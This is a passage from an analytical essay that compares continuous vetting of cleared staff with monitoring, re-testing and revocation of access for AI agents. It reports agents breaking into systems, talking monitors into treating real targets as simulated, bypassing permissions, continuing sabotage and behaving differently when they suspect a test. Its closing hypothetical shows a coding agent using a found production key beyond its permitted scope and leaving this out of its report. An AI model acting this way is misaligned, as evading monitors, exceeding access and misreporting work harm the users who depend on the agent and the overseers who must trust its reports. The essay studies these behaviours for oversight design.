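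A change also affects earlier approvals. In another of Shajari's examples, a trading agent's approved order is waiting in a queue when new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. If the system checks authority only at approval, the order goes through anyway. Shajari proposes numbering each successive state of the agent's authority and checking the number again at the moment of the trade. An order approved under number 41 then fails if the current number is 42, and the agent has to ask for approval again.

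### Which human checks have an agent counterpart?

The checks on cleared staff look for signs of trouble in a person's life outside work. Few of them translate directly.

| Check on a person | Nearest check on an agent | Main weakness of the agent check |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Known incidents involving the same model or configuration | Many incidents stay private, and a new version has no history |
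| Finances | None | An agent has no debts or salary |
| Foreign travel | Log of the outside websites, documents and services the agent has used | Hostile instructions can also arrive through a trusted source |
| Self-report | The agent's own account of a mistake or broken rule | The account may be false or incomplete |
| Colleague's report | A report from a user, or an alert from a second model that reads the trajectory | Users overlook things, and the second model may have the same blind spots |
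| Questionnaire every five years | Questions to the model about what it would do | Its answers may not match its actions |

An organization would gain little by copying the human list item by item, as the row on finances shows. Unusual spending by an agent would matter as part of its conduct, and would appear in the trajectory or the bill. The row on travel has a better counterpart. Officials ask about foreign trips partly because of the people an employee might meet there, and an agent comes into contact with outsiders whenever it reads text they wrote.

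Questionnaires are an unreliable substitute, although a model will answer thousands of questions cheaply. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently launched an attack in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Its answers were correct, but they did not predict what it did. An employee may also give an investigator the right answer and then do the wrong thing, but unlike a model, the employee risks losing a career.

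One useful check is to put the same configuration back into the same situation with a single fact changed, as Anthropic did when it restarted Mythos 5 with edited evidence. Investigators can't rerun an employee's past situation this way to see, for example, whether a clearer warning would have changed the outcome. Such reruns are much better evidence of what drives an agent's behavior than anything the agent writes about itself.

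### Reviewing live work at OpenAI

Tests leave out most of what an agent will encounter on the job, so the remaining layer of vetting is a review of its actual work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that the purpose of monitoring is to detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorized actions, and strategies that nobody approved. This review draws mainly on the organization's own records, whereas continuous vetting of people mostly searches records made elsewhere.

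In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors agents that write code inside the company. It says the monitoring covers 99.9% of this internal coding traffic. The rest comes mainly from custom or local setups, which it was working to include. The monitor is a language model, which at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking. It receives everything the agent saw, every action and tool call, and the reasoning the agent wrote along the way. OpenAI sends the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

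The program had then been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of trajectories, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations produced alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. The monitor also caught every case employees had reported separately, and others they had not reported.

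The alerts included attempts to upload files to the public internet. In another case, an automated process kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of these requests, the agent began giving the "user" instructions, including one to delete a folder that normally holds login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, but at least one reader thought it looked more like an attempt to make the questions stop. The monitor could flag the conversation, but interpreting it took human judgement.

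Thirty minutes is very fast compared with personnel security, where nobody can say how long a validated alert takes to produce a decision. It would have been fast enough to interrupt the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, but too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. OpenAI hopes to make the monitor quick enough to check some actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists after-the-fact monitoring alongside blocking measures, including classifiers that can stop an action and reviews of proposed code changes. An organization needs both, because it can't write a blocking rule for a problem it has never seen.

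Gaps in monitoring coverage are easy to overlook when everything is going well. ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on that risk report, notes that Anthropic's monitoring did not yet reach all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. After one incident in which an agent bypassed its permissions, Anthropic could not confirm part of its account of the incident because it had no monitoring record to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the monitoring to most other internal use of its agents and building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. OpenAI's gap is small, at less than 0.1%, but custom setups deserve attention first because agents in them are most likely to have unusual tools or permissions.

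OpenAI's monitors might collude with the models they check. A reader asked the OpenAI researcher who had shared the results why, if the latest model began to scheme, another copy of it would report this. The researcher agreed that collusion was a concern and that the company needed to measure it, but thought the most capable models were still the best monitors on balance. OpenAI also has several different monitors, including older models, check every trajectory. The misbehavior OpenAI mostly sees is an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to complete it, rather than loyalty to other models.

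This is a reasonable answer to the fear of collusion, but it is less reassuring about mistakes that monitors could share without colluding. Some of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they accepted the model's argument that its targets were simulated. Older models from the same company may be open to the same arguments. A monitor from another developer would probably give more independent results, though Järviniemi and colleagues' findings suggest that it would still share some weaknesses. Fixed rules, such as an alert whenever a coding agent touches a production database, don't depend on a model's judgement.

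Another reader thought that catching everything employees had reported was a low bar, since it did not show how the monitor would handle an agent trying to avoid detection. The researcher replied that OpenAI's models were very easy to monitor at the time, and that testing the monitor against harder cases was a high priority. The claim that the models are easy to monitor is now out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. A monitor therefore also needs re-testing, and a new model version is a good occasion for it.

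### What a better test score proves

Results from Anthropic's recent models show that re-testing is useful but has limits. In the simulated version of the break-in exercise, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5.

A difference this large between two versions of one product is the best argument for vetting configurations instead of names. A company that had approved "Mythos" based on the newer results would have been badly wrong about the older model. But a company can't tell from a better score in a hacking exercise how often the model would overstep its limits in ordinary work.

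AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of test runs, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. This makes the model's conduct in tests weaker evidence of how it will behave at work.

Test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if it acts differently when it suspects a test, and little is known about whether it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the score meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether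 it made the model behave better or worse. A buyer would therefore not know how much to discount a good test score.

The same uncertainty affects the improvement since Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether later models did better because of improved training or because the models recognized an evaluation. Both could be true, and either would lower the rate of misconduct.

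A new version can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. In earlier tests by AISI, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started sabotaging safety research unprompted, and both refused to help with it much less often than earlier models. But Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that had already begun. An organization that re-tested only for known faults would have missed this increase.

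A failed test is easier to interpret than a pass, because a model that passes may have recognized the test. A failure shows that the model is capable of the bad conduct and willing to engage in it under some conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Mythos 5 had also described a setting as simulated when real people were involved. A failed re-test can therefore be enough to withhold access, while a pass supports only as much access as the organization can limit and monitor.

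## How many false alarms would continuous vetting of agents raise, and what would they cost?

If serious misconduct by agents is rare, most alerts about it will be false, even from a very accurate monitor. A large company with a good monitor could easily get 100 false alerts for every true one. It can handle them if each alert takes a reviewer 15 minutes with a log, but probably not if each one stops the agent everywhere.

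### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US government met this problem with the lie detector. The Department of Energy used polygraph tests to screen staff at its laboratories, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed how well such screening could work. The committee behind it imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfection. It thought real polygraphs would do worse. An examiner can choose how much evidence of lying it takes to fail somebody, and the committee worked out the results for two settings:

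| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| High threshold, to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

At the low threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails, because loyal employees far outnumber spies. The test wrongly fails about 1,600 of the 9,990 loyal employees, which makes the eight spies who also fail hard to find, even though a 16% error rate may sound tolerable for so serious a purpose. The high threshold makes a failed test ten times as informative, but most of the spies pass.

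The committee compared this with medicine, where doctors use imperfect screening tests if a more accurate test can check the positives. The polygraph had no such follow-up test. If agencies used it at all, the committee wanted them to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against the employee. At $5,596 each, the price of a Top Secret reinvestigation in the RAND study, investigating all 1,606 people who failed would cost about $9 million, or $1.1 million per spy if the investigators recognized all eight.

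Agents are much better suited to screening in this respect, because a reviewer can read the trajectory and usually find out within minutes whether an agent deleted a table or used a key that nobody had given it, though finding out why is harder. The National Research Council similarly distinguished polygraph questions about a specific incident, which have clear answers, from general questions about whether someone has ever betrayed secrets. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, so they could not justify general screening. By the same reasoning, a monitor that detects particular acts deserves more confidence than one that judges an agent's loyalty.

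### One million runs a month

Three numbers determine the precision of a monitor, which is the share of its alerts that are true. The base rate *b* is the share of runs with misconduct. The detection rate *d* is the share of those runs that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless runs that it also flags. Then:

precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

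The numerator is the share of all runs that are both bad and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all runs that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose a company's agents complete one million runs a month, and 1 in 100,000, or 10 runs, involves serious misconduct. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In an average month it then raises 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alerts are true. At 15 minutes per alert, review takes about 250 hours a month, or one and a half full-time jobs. That is almost 27 hours for each true alert.

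These inputs are illustrative, and the base rate is the one a company is least likely to know. It also matters enormously. Here is the same monitor on the same million runs:

| Runs with misconduct | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Precision figures from a test can therefore badly mislead a company, because tests contain far more misconduct than ordinary work does. In the British hacking exercise, where Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, more than 99% of the alarms from the monitor in this example would be correct. A buyer should instead ask for the detection rate and the false-positive rate, with the false-positive rate measured on ordinary work like its own.

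Better detection would hardly improve precision, because even a perfect detection rate would add only half a true alert a month and leave the 1,000 false ones. For half of all alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 105,000. Some progress looks possible, since OpenAI's monitor of coding agents raised only about 1,000 moderate alerts on tens of millions of runs. Its false-positive rate at that level of severity was therefore at most about 1 in 10,000. But a monitor that misses a lot would also raise few alerts, so a buyer would also want to know how much it misses.

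Checking continuously gives a system more chances to be wrong. If a daily check on an employee had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the employee would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, record checks on people can avoid much of this because software can recognize an old arrest record that it has already reported, but this is harder with agents because every run is new.

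Because an agent's copies share faults and run so many times, a company can learn something from the monthly total of alerts even when most single alerts are false. Suppose a new model version causes 100 extra bad runs a month, and the monitor raises 95 extra alerts. A total of about 1,000 would typically vary by about 32 by chance alone, so a jump of 95 would stand out. The method fails if the agent's tasks change at the same time, since different work produces different false alarms. It has no real equivalent for a single employee, who may trigger only one alert in a whole career.

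### What a second review adds

Suppose every alert goes to a second reviewer, who keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. About 8.6 true alerts and 10 false ones remain, so precision rises from 0.9% to 46%, while detection falls from 95% to 85.5%. If the second reviewer is a model, people have fewer than 20 alerts left to read, which takes under five hours.

The company saves about 245 hours of reading but misses roughly one more serious case each month. That trade looks good for an agent that can only propose changes for someone else to approve, but bad for one that can delete customer records, because losing one database could easily cost more than paying people to do the reading.

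The improvement in precision depends on the two reviewers making independent errors, meaning that the second is no more likely to flag a harmless run that the first wrongly flagged than any other harmless run. Two language models reading the same trajectory probably don't err independently. If 100 of the 1,000 false alerts would look bad to any model, perhaps because the agent was deleting test data with alarming names, the second reviewer keeps about 109 false alerts instead of 10, and precision drops from 46% to 7%.

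Misconduct that both reviewers tend to miss is a different problem, because the second reviewer checks only the runs that the first one flagged and can't catch what the first one missed. The monitors that missed the Mythos 5 break-in, for instance, would never have sent the case to a second reviewer.

Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would rarely reveal such misses either. In the example, the first monitor misses one bad run every two months, and someone who read 1,000 unflagged runs a month would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. A company therefore has to estimate its detection rate mostly from cases it stages itself, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those cases resemble real misconduct.

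The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons for using several screening methods in sequence, as doctors do, but found no serious research on using them this way to catch security threats. Companies with agents can do that research more easily because they can run two monitors on the same stored trajectories and count how often both make the same mistake.

### The load on the US system

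Continuous vetting of people raises about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled, according to the Performance Accountability Council. These alerts contain information that nobody had reported and that someone needs to review. At that rate, a person would have slightly more than one alert on average over a 25-year career.

The number of alerts needing review has varied widely. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, puts it at about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 and more than 100,000 by the spring of 2025. For *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for cleared staff, Jones measured the bars in the council's later charts and found a peak near 125,000 that summer, then about 50,000 in each of the next two quarters. The council did not explain the drop.

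Investigators have nevertheless fallen behind. Pending investigations prompted by alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The previous year's peak may only then have been reaching investigators. The same document lists more than 152,000 pending investigations of all kinds, while the council's main report for the quarter, which may count fewer types of case, lists 121,000. The council warns in the main report that the growing inventory could slow background investigations. Alerts about people who already have clearances may therefore make new applicants wait longer.

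Contractors also complain about the effect on existing staff. At a September 2026 meeting of a federal committee on contractor security, LaToya Coleman of the defense contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts or programs. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that she asked for expected processing times. ClearanceJobs adds that some people with open alerts still work in trusted positions, and that their employers have no reliable timeline for a decision.

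If an alert is serious enough to keep someone out of a new program, an official should quickly review the access that person already has, and if it is trivial, it should not hold up the move. Treating the two differently may be justified in some cases, since the new program may be more sensitive. But a slow review prevents the employer from moving the person while leaving the government with most of the risk from their existing access.

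Part of the delay comes from trying to find people who have changed jobs. The contractors suggested bringing in the employer's own security officer earlier, because that officer knows who still works there and how to reach them. Similarly, a company with many agents should give each configuration a named owner before issuing it any credentials, because an alert about an agent that no team admits to running could go unresolved for a long time.

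Alert counts from different agencies are hard to compare. The Department of Homeland Security told the September meeting that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, about ten times the latest figure for actionable alerts in the council's charts. It was presumably counting every match its software produced. The department rated 92% of its alerts low risk, 6% medium and 2% high, which works out to about 10,000 high-risk alerts. It took 13 days on average to review an alert, but the average does not show whether it reviewed the high-risk ones sooner.

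### Alerts that are true but trivial

An alert can waste a reviewer's time without being false. In 2017, GAO described how Defense Department analysts sorted alerts from a pilot program that had enrolled about 500,000 people. They counted an alert as valid only if it concerned the right person, was new to the department and mattered to the clearance. An alert about the arrest of someone else with the same name would fail the first test, a false alarm in the ordinary sense. An alert about a bankruptcy the employee had already reported would fail the second, even though the record is accurate.

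By February 2017, the pilot had produced these results:

| Stage or outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 12,400 |
| Valid alerts | 2,064 |
| Completed cases | 1,307 |
| Closed in the person's favor, with information added to the file | 859 |
| Person had left or no longer needed access | 375 |
| Revocation, condition or warning | 62 |

One alert in six was valid. About 5% of the completed cases ended in a sanction of any kind, or 0.5% of all alerts. The final share must have been somewhat higher, because more than a third of the valid alerts were still open.

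The figures do not separate revocations from warnings. Federal News Network reported that 48 of the 500,000 people in the pilot had lost their clearances, or about 1 in 10,000, though that count may be from a different date. A smaller pilot at the State Department had led to no revocations by March 2017. In the earlier Army trial, 1 person in 61 lost a clearance. The gap is too large to be chance, and probably arose because the programs searched different records and had finished different numbers of cases. This 2017 breakdown seems to be the latest available. The council's quarterly reports give the number of alerts but not their outcomes.

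The 859 favorable cases were still useful, because each added something to a file and a later reviewer may see a pattern in several minor entries. Nobody was able to do that for the Navy Yard gunman. The 375 people who left are harder to interpret, because their cases ended without a judgement. Companies that replace agent configurations every few weeks will have many cases that end this way, since retiring the old version closes the file without showing whether the new one has the same fault.

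For agents, false and trivial alerts need different remedies. If a monitor misclassifies a test database as a live one, its developers should correct the monitor. If it correctly reports, hundreds of times a month, that an agent is reading harmless files with an administrator's key, the company should give the agent a key with fewer permissions. This would stop the alerts and remove the danger of the agent having administrator access. Raising the monitor's threshold would also stop the alerts, but it would leave that danger in place.

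### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can do lasting harm to a person. The National Research Council warned that agencies could lose skilled staff who had come under suspicion because of a false result, or who feared they would. Suspended employees may also go without pay. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* explains that a contractor's employee who is eventually cleared has one year to petition the Defense Department for lost earnings, and must show by clear and convincing evidence that the department's gross negligence caused the loss. The employer receives no compensation for the time the post was empty.

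Some mistakes go uncaught well after the first alert. Before the Defense Department can deny or revoke a contractor employee's clearance, it must set out its case in a statement of reasons, which its own lawyers check. Over about a year, they reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90, almost 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate, according to NISPPAC (2026), the minutes of the contractor security committee's March meeting. Officials had already examined each case by then, so the error rate is a strong argument for another check before anyone loses a job, and for rights of appeal afterward.

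Wrongly suspending an agent harms the people who depend on it, since the agent itself has no salary or reputation to lose. Because copies share a configuration, a suspension can affect many of these people at once. In the example, suppose that every alert stopped all copies until a reviewer had spent 15 minutes on it. Over its million runs, the agent would be out of service for about 250 hours, a third of the month, even with a reviewer available day and night. If 40 people were waiting for it each time, they would lose about 10,000 hours of work, compared with the reviewers' 250.

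Pausing only the run that raised the alert would be much less disruptive. It would interrupt about 1,000 runs out of a million, and the other copies would carry on. The risk is that a real fault could recur in another copy before the reviewer finished. One unreviewed alert with a 0.9% chance of being true rarely justifies stopping every copy, but a confirmed case or a sudden cluster of similar alerts might.

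False alarms may also push work onto unmonitored systems. A developer whose agent keeps stopping for no good reason has a motive to run it from a personal laptop or a custom setup that the monitor doesn't cover. The alert count would then fall because less of the agent's work was being monitored. Employees who fear a false accusation can leave or keep quiet, but they can't so easily move their whole job to a place where the checks don't apply.

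### Reviewers who stop reading

At 0.9% precision, a reviewer would spend three working days going through more than 100 alerts to find one true case. A reviewer who closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time and would look efficient. Fisher and Galluzzo fear the same reflex in people who approve agents' requests in advance, a task that also trains people to expect that nothing is wrong.

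If tired reviewers dismiss half of the true alerts instead of 10%, total detection falls from 85.5% to 47.5%. This damage is easy to underestimate because a serious case that they dismiss looks like any of the thousand false alarms. The company's records would show many reviews and few incidents.

A company can estimate what share of real misconduct its reviewers dismiss by mixing staged cases into the queue and counting how many of those they dismiss. This works only if reviewers can't tell which cases are staged. Fifty staged cases a month would take reviewers about 12 extra hours to read. They would also raise the share of alerts worth keeping from 0.9% to 5.6%, which gives reviewers more reason to stay attentive.

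Sending people fewer alerts would help too. A model can sort the alerts first, leaving people to review those that remain. Boredom doesn't affect the model's sorting, though it may have blind spots. Staff who read 20 alerts a month and find that nearly half are real have good reason to keep reading them. Alerts from fixed rules, such as those on production databases, should still go straight to a person.

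Managers can become complacent too. The National Research Council worried that too much faith in the polygraph would lead agencies to relax their other precautions. Similarly, a company that trusts its monitor too much could widen an agent's permissions after a few quiet months in which nobody was really reading the alerts.

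## By what criteria should an agent lose its access, and who should judge?

Once a reviewer confirms that an agent misused its access, someone has to decide whether the agent keeps it. US officials use written criteria to make that decision about people, and many of those criteria would work for agents with some changes. The hearings and appeals that protect people are worth keeping for agents in a shorter form, because they also catch mistakes. Anyone responsible for an agent should be able to suspend it at once, but someone who neither runs the agent nor investigated it should make the lasting decision.

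### The criteria for people

US agencies decide clearance cases under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, usually called SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence signed them in December 2016 after eight years of study, according to ClearanceJobs, and they took effect on June 8, 2017. Pentagon judges were still applying them in May 2026.

The guidelines cover thirteen areas: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each area has an explanation of why it bears on trust, followed by lists of disqualifying and mitigating conditions. For example, a history of unpaid debts is disqualifying, but an adjudicator can discount debts that came from a medical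 emergency if the person acted responsibly.

The adjudicator then considers the whole person, using nine factors:

- how serious the conduct was
- its circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were doing
- how often and how recently it happened
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether they took part voluntarily
- whether they have changed since
- their motive
- whether someone could use the matter to put pressure on them
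- how likely it is to happen again

The guidelines call for "an overall common sense judgment" rather than a points system. Officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, and therefore against the person. If the person already has a clearance, the adjudicator also considers whether they reported the problem themselves and answered questions truthfully.

Officials have options short of revocation. For a less serious matter, an official can leave the clearance in place with a warning. If the matter is serious but the risk is manageable, the official can attach conditions, such as extra monitoring or limits on access.

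### An administrator who changed his coworkers' passwords

The guideline on information technology comes closest to covering what privileged agents do. Its disqualifying conditions include entering a system without authorization, destroying data, denying other people access, and using one system to break into another. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hears the Pentagon's clearance cases. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02486* (2025), DOHA administrative judge Eric Borgstrom applied the guideline to a systems administrator at a defense contractor.

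At an earlier job, the man had changed the passwords of one or more coworkers about six times after they raised their voices or insulted him. They then had to ask him for help logging in. He joked about it with his team, and team leaders discouraged it but never reprimanded him. In March 2024 he answered "no" to a question about such conduct on his clearance form, but he admitted it to an investigator the following month.

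Borgstrom found that the man had denied others access to a system and used it without authorization, and then considered four mitigating conditions:

| Mitigating condition | Why it did not apply |
|---|---|
| The conduct was long ago or in unusual circumstances, and is unlikely to recur | The dates were unclear, and the man identified no unusual circumstances |
| It was minor and meant only to help the organization work efficiently | He acted out of spite |
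| It was unintentional, and he promptly corrected and reported it | He knew that it was prohibited |
| It came from poor training or unclear instructions | Nothing suggested this |

The man's team lead and a coworker at his new job praised his integrity, but neither seemed to know about the passwords. References can help when the people giving them know more. ClearanceJobs describes an appeal in which coworkers' testimony helped a cybersecurity professional despite a serious violation.

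Borgstrom denied the clearance but left open the possibility that the man could get one later. The known harm was only inconvenience and delay, so the deliberate misuse of administrator rights decided the case. The same distinction applies to agents, because a system may accept a command that nobody authorized the agent to give.

### The process that people receive

Executive Order 12968 entitles government staff who face losing their eligibility to a written explanation, the documents behind it, a lawyer at their own expense and a chance to reply. They can appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. They can also appear in person before an authority other than the one that investigated them. For military and civilian staff of the Pentagon, judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals hold this hearing and send a recommended decision to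 an appeals board, according to the office's *Personal Appearance Program*.

Contractors' employees have a separate process under *EO 10865*, an order from 1960. They receive a statement of reasons, reply in writing under oath, and can then appear in person. The government must support any disputed facts with "substantial evidence", which can be less than a preponderance (Jones, *DOHA Hearings*). The employee must then persuade the judge that the concern no longer justifies withholding access.

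The process took 240 days in the administrator's case, from the statement of reasons to the decision, and 266 days in a software engineer's case that Jones describes. Both figures include 43 days when a government shutdown had sent the judges home.

Courts offer little help to someone wrongly denied a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had dismissed a laborer at a submarine base after denying him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the civil service appeals board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether its security judgement was right. The majority wrote that these decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials". Most mistakes of judgement therefore have to be caught inside the executive branch, so it matters a great deal who hears the appeal.

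For more than a year, starting in October 2024, the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) allowed DCSA, the agency that conducts most background investigations, to hold the personal hearings as well. In the department's *Legal Determination* (February 6, 2026), its general counsel, Earl Matthews, found that this broke the rule against hearings by the investigating entity. He also found that DCSA had failed to meet requirements on lawyers, witnesses and the timely release of evidence.

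Matthews declared void every decision based on DCSA's own hearings, which ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) calls the most consequential part of the memo. DOHA must now review the cases people lost for denials of due process. It must also review the cases people won for errors that may have harmed national security, and it can order a new hearing.

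Not all recent changes have strengthened the process. In January the Air Force stopped holding hearings for appeals over its special access programs, which protect especially sensitive projects. A deputy director now decides from the documents, and the office's director makes the final decision, according to Federal News Network (2026). Dan Meyer, a lawyer, told the outlet that the change might be benign if people could still respond in writing.

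Under the February memo, agency heads could still suspend access at any time. People have a right to this process before a lasting decision, but not before an emergency suspension.

### Protecting the person and correcting mistakes

A hearing protects people from losing their livelihood unfairly and gives the organization a chance to discover its own mistakes. An agent has no livelihood, and if it also has no interests of its own, as is usually assumed, it does not need that protection. A hearing would still help the organization catch mistakes, because wrongly revoking access takes a useful tool from the people who rely on it, and wrongly preserving access leaves a dangerous one in place.

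Appeals sometimes change results. In fiscal 1995, Pentagon employees appealed 228 revocations and got 47 clearances back, about one in five, according to Government Executive's *Access Denied* (1997). They also appealed 135 denials and won 20. These figures are old, people with good cases may be more likely to appeal, and some may have won with new evidence. But the Pentagon's lawyers recently rejected almost 9% of statements of reasons before any judge saw them, so such cases still contain errors.

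For an agent, the useful parts of a formal hearing are a written statement of what it did, the evidence, a chance to answer, and a decision by somebody new to the case. Oaths and lawyers would add nothing. The team that owns the agent can explain what the task required, and the supplier may know about similar behavior in other settings. The agent can also give an account, which the reviewer should check against the trajectory.

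A personal appearance would also add little. Borgstrom noted that without a hearing, no one could observe the administrator's testimony and assess his credibility. Rerunning the original situation would be a better way to assess an agent's credibility.

SEAD 4 also prohibits action against anyone based solely on an examiner's reading of a polygraph. A similar rule would suit the models that monitor agents. A high score from a monitor could justify suspending an agent's access, but a reviewer should find the suspected act in the record before revoking it.

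The Pentagon's review of cases that people won is also worth copying. An agent's owner will probably contest a harsh decision, but nobody has much reason to contest a lenient one. An independent reviewer could reopen a few randomly chosen lenient decisions each quarter.

### Which of the thirteen areas apply to agents

Three of the areas transfer with little change, six need translation and four lapse:

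| Area for people | Use for agents | What a reviewer would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Handling protected information | Transfers | Reading, copying or sending data that the task does not require |
| Use of information technology | Transfers | Using credentials or systems without authorization, or evading a restriction |
| Personal conduct | Transfers, mainly for candor | False or incomplete accounts of its work |
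| Foreign influence | Needs translation | Following instructions that outsiders planted in files, messages or web pages |
| Allegiance and foreign preference | Need translation | Pursuing goals that conflict with the organization's, perhaps because of tampering during training |
| Outside activities | Needs translation | Carrying data or memory from one client's work into another's |
| Psychological conditions | Needs translation | Erratic behavior in long or confusing runs |
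| Criminal conduct | Needs translation | Confirmed incidents elsewhere involving the same model |
| Finances, alcohol, drugs and sexual behavior | Lapse | Nothing |

The foreign influence criterion changes considerably when it is applied to agents instead of people. For a person, the concern is that a relative, friend or business partner abroad might manipulate them or pull at their loyalties. An adjudicator can discount a person's casual and infrequent contacts, but not an agent's, because a single planted sentence may be enough to manipulate it. The reviewer therefore needs to know who can write to the sources that the agent reads.

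Candor also has to be judged carefully in agents. A false statement by an employee counts as evidence of bad character, especially if the employee meant to deceive, but a model can produce one without any settled intention. The statement still matters, because a team that can't rely on an agent's reports has to check everything the agent does. The reviewer can measure how often the reports are wrong without deciding whether the agent intended to deceive.

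The mitigating conditions apply less well to agents than the concerns do. For example, people can mature with time, so a theft at 20 matters less when they are 45. A model whose weights and instructions stay the same does not mature, and six months without an incident count only if the agent faced the same temptation during them. Unclear instructions are a better excuse for an agent than for an employee, because an agent often has no other source of knowledge about local rules. In that case, the organization should correct the instructions and test whether they caused the problem.

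For people, misuse is mitigated if it was minor and meant only to make the organization more efficient. Applying this condition to agents would be dangerous. Most of their known misconduct happened while they were trying to finish a task, so the condition would excuse much of what an organization needs to stop. An employee who bends a rule to meet a deadline is usually less worrying than one who wants revenge, but in an agent, excessive persistence is often the fault itself.

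The rule about doubt also needs a limit. Nobody can yet establish with confidence why a model behaves as it does, so applying the rule strictly would deny every agent all credentials. A more workable rule would withhold only the access that is in doubt. If a reviewer can't tell whether an agent would misuse control of a live database, the agent should not have that control, but it might still propose changes for a person to approve.

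### A coding agent finds a key

Suppose a company's coding agent can read the repository and propose changes but can't merge or deploy them. A developer asks it to fix a failing test in the billing software and to work only in the test environment. The test fails because the test database lacks a table.

The agent finds an old script containing an administrator key to the live database. It writes in its reasoning that the key seems to belong to production but that reading will do no harm. It uses the key to look up the table's layout, opens 20 customer records to check the format, and builds the missing table. In its final message, the agent reports that the test now passes but does not mention the key. A fixed rule on the live database has already raised an alert. The security team suspends every copy of the agent and replaces the key, so the old one no longer works.

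**Seriousness.** The reviewer should rate this incident as serious, although the damage was small. The agent changed nothing in the live database and sent nothing outside the company, but it opened private records, and the key would have let it delete the whole database. The PocketOS agent also started by finding a key in the code. Under the guidelines for people, the incident would count as unauthorized entry and as viewing information beyond a need to know.

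**Knowledge.** The developer's instruction was clear, and the agent's reasoning correctly identified the key as a production key. Written reasoning may not reflect what caused the action, so the company reruns the scenario 200 times with the original key and 200 times with the key labeled as a test key. The agent uses the original key in 30 runs and the relabeled key in 120. The label evidently affects what the agent does, but recognizing a production key does not reliably stop the agent from using it.

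**Recurrence.** Thirty of 200 runs is 15%. The company also searches its stored trajectories and finds 40 earlier runs in which the agent came across a stray key. The agent used the key in five of them. An adjudicator might forgive an employee for a single lapse in unusual circumstances, but this agent does it habitually.

**Candor.** When the developer asks about the key, the agent gives a full and accurate account. Under SEAD 4, people get credit for correcting an omission before anyone confronts them with it, which the agent did not do. The agent used the key in 30 reruns and mentioned it in only 3 of them, so its reports can't serve as a safeguard.

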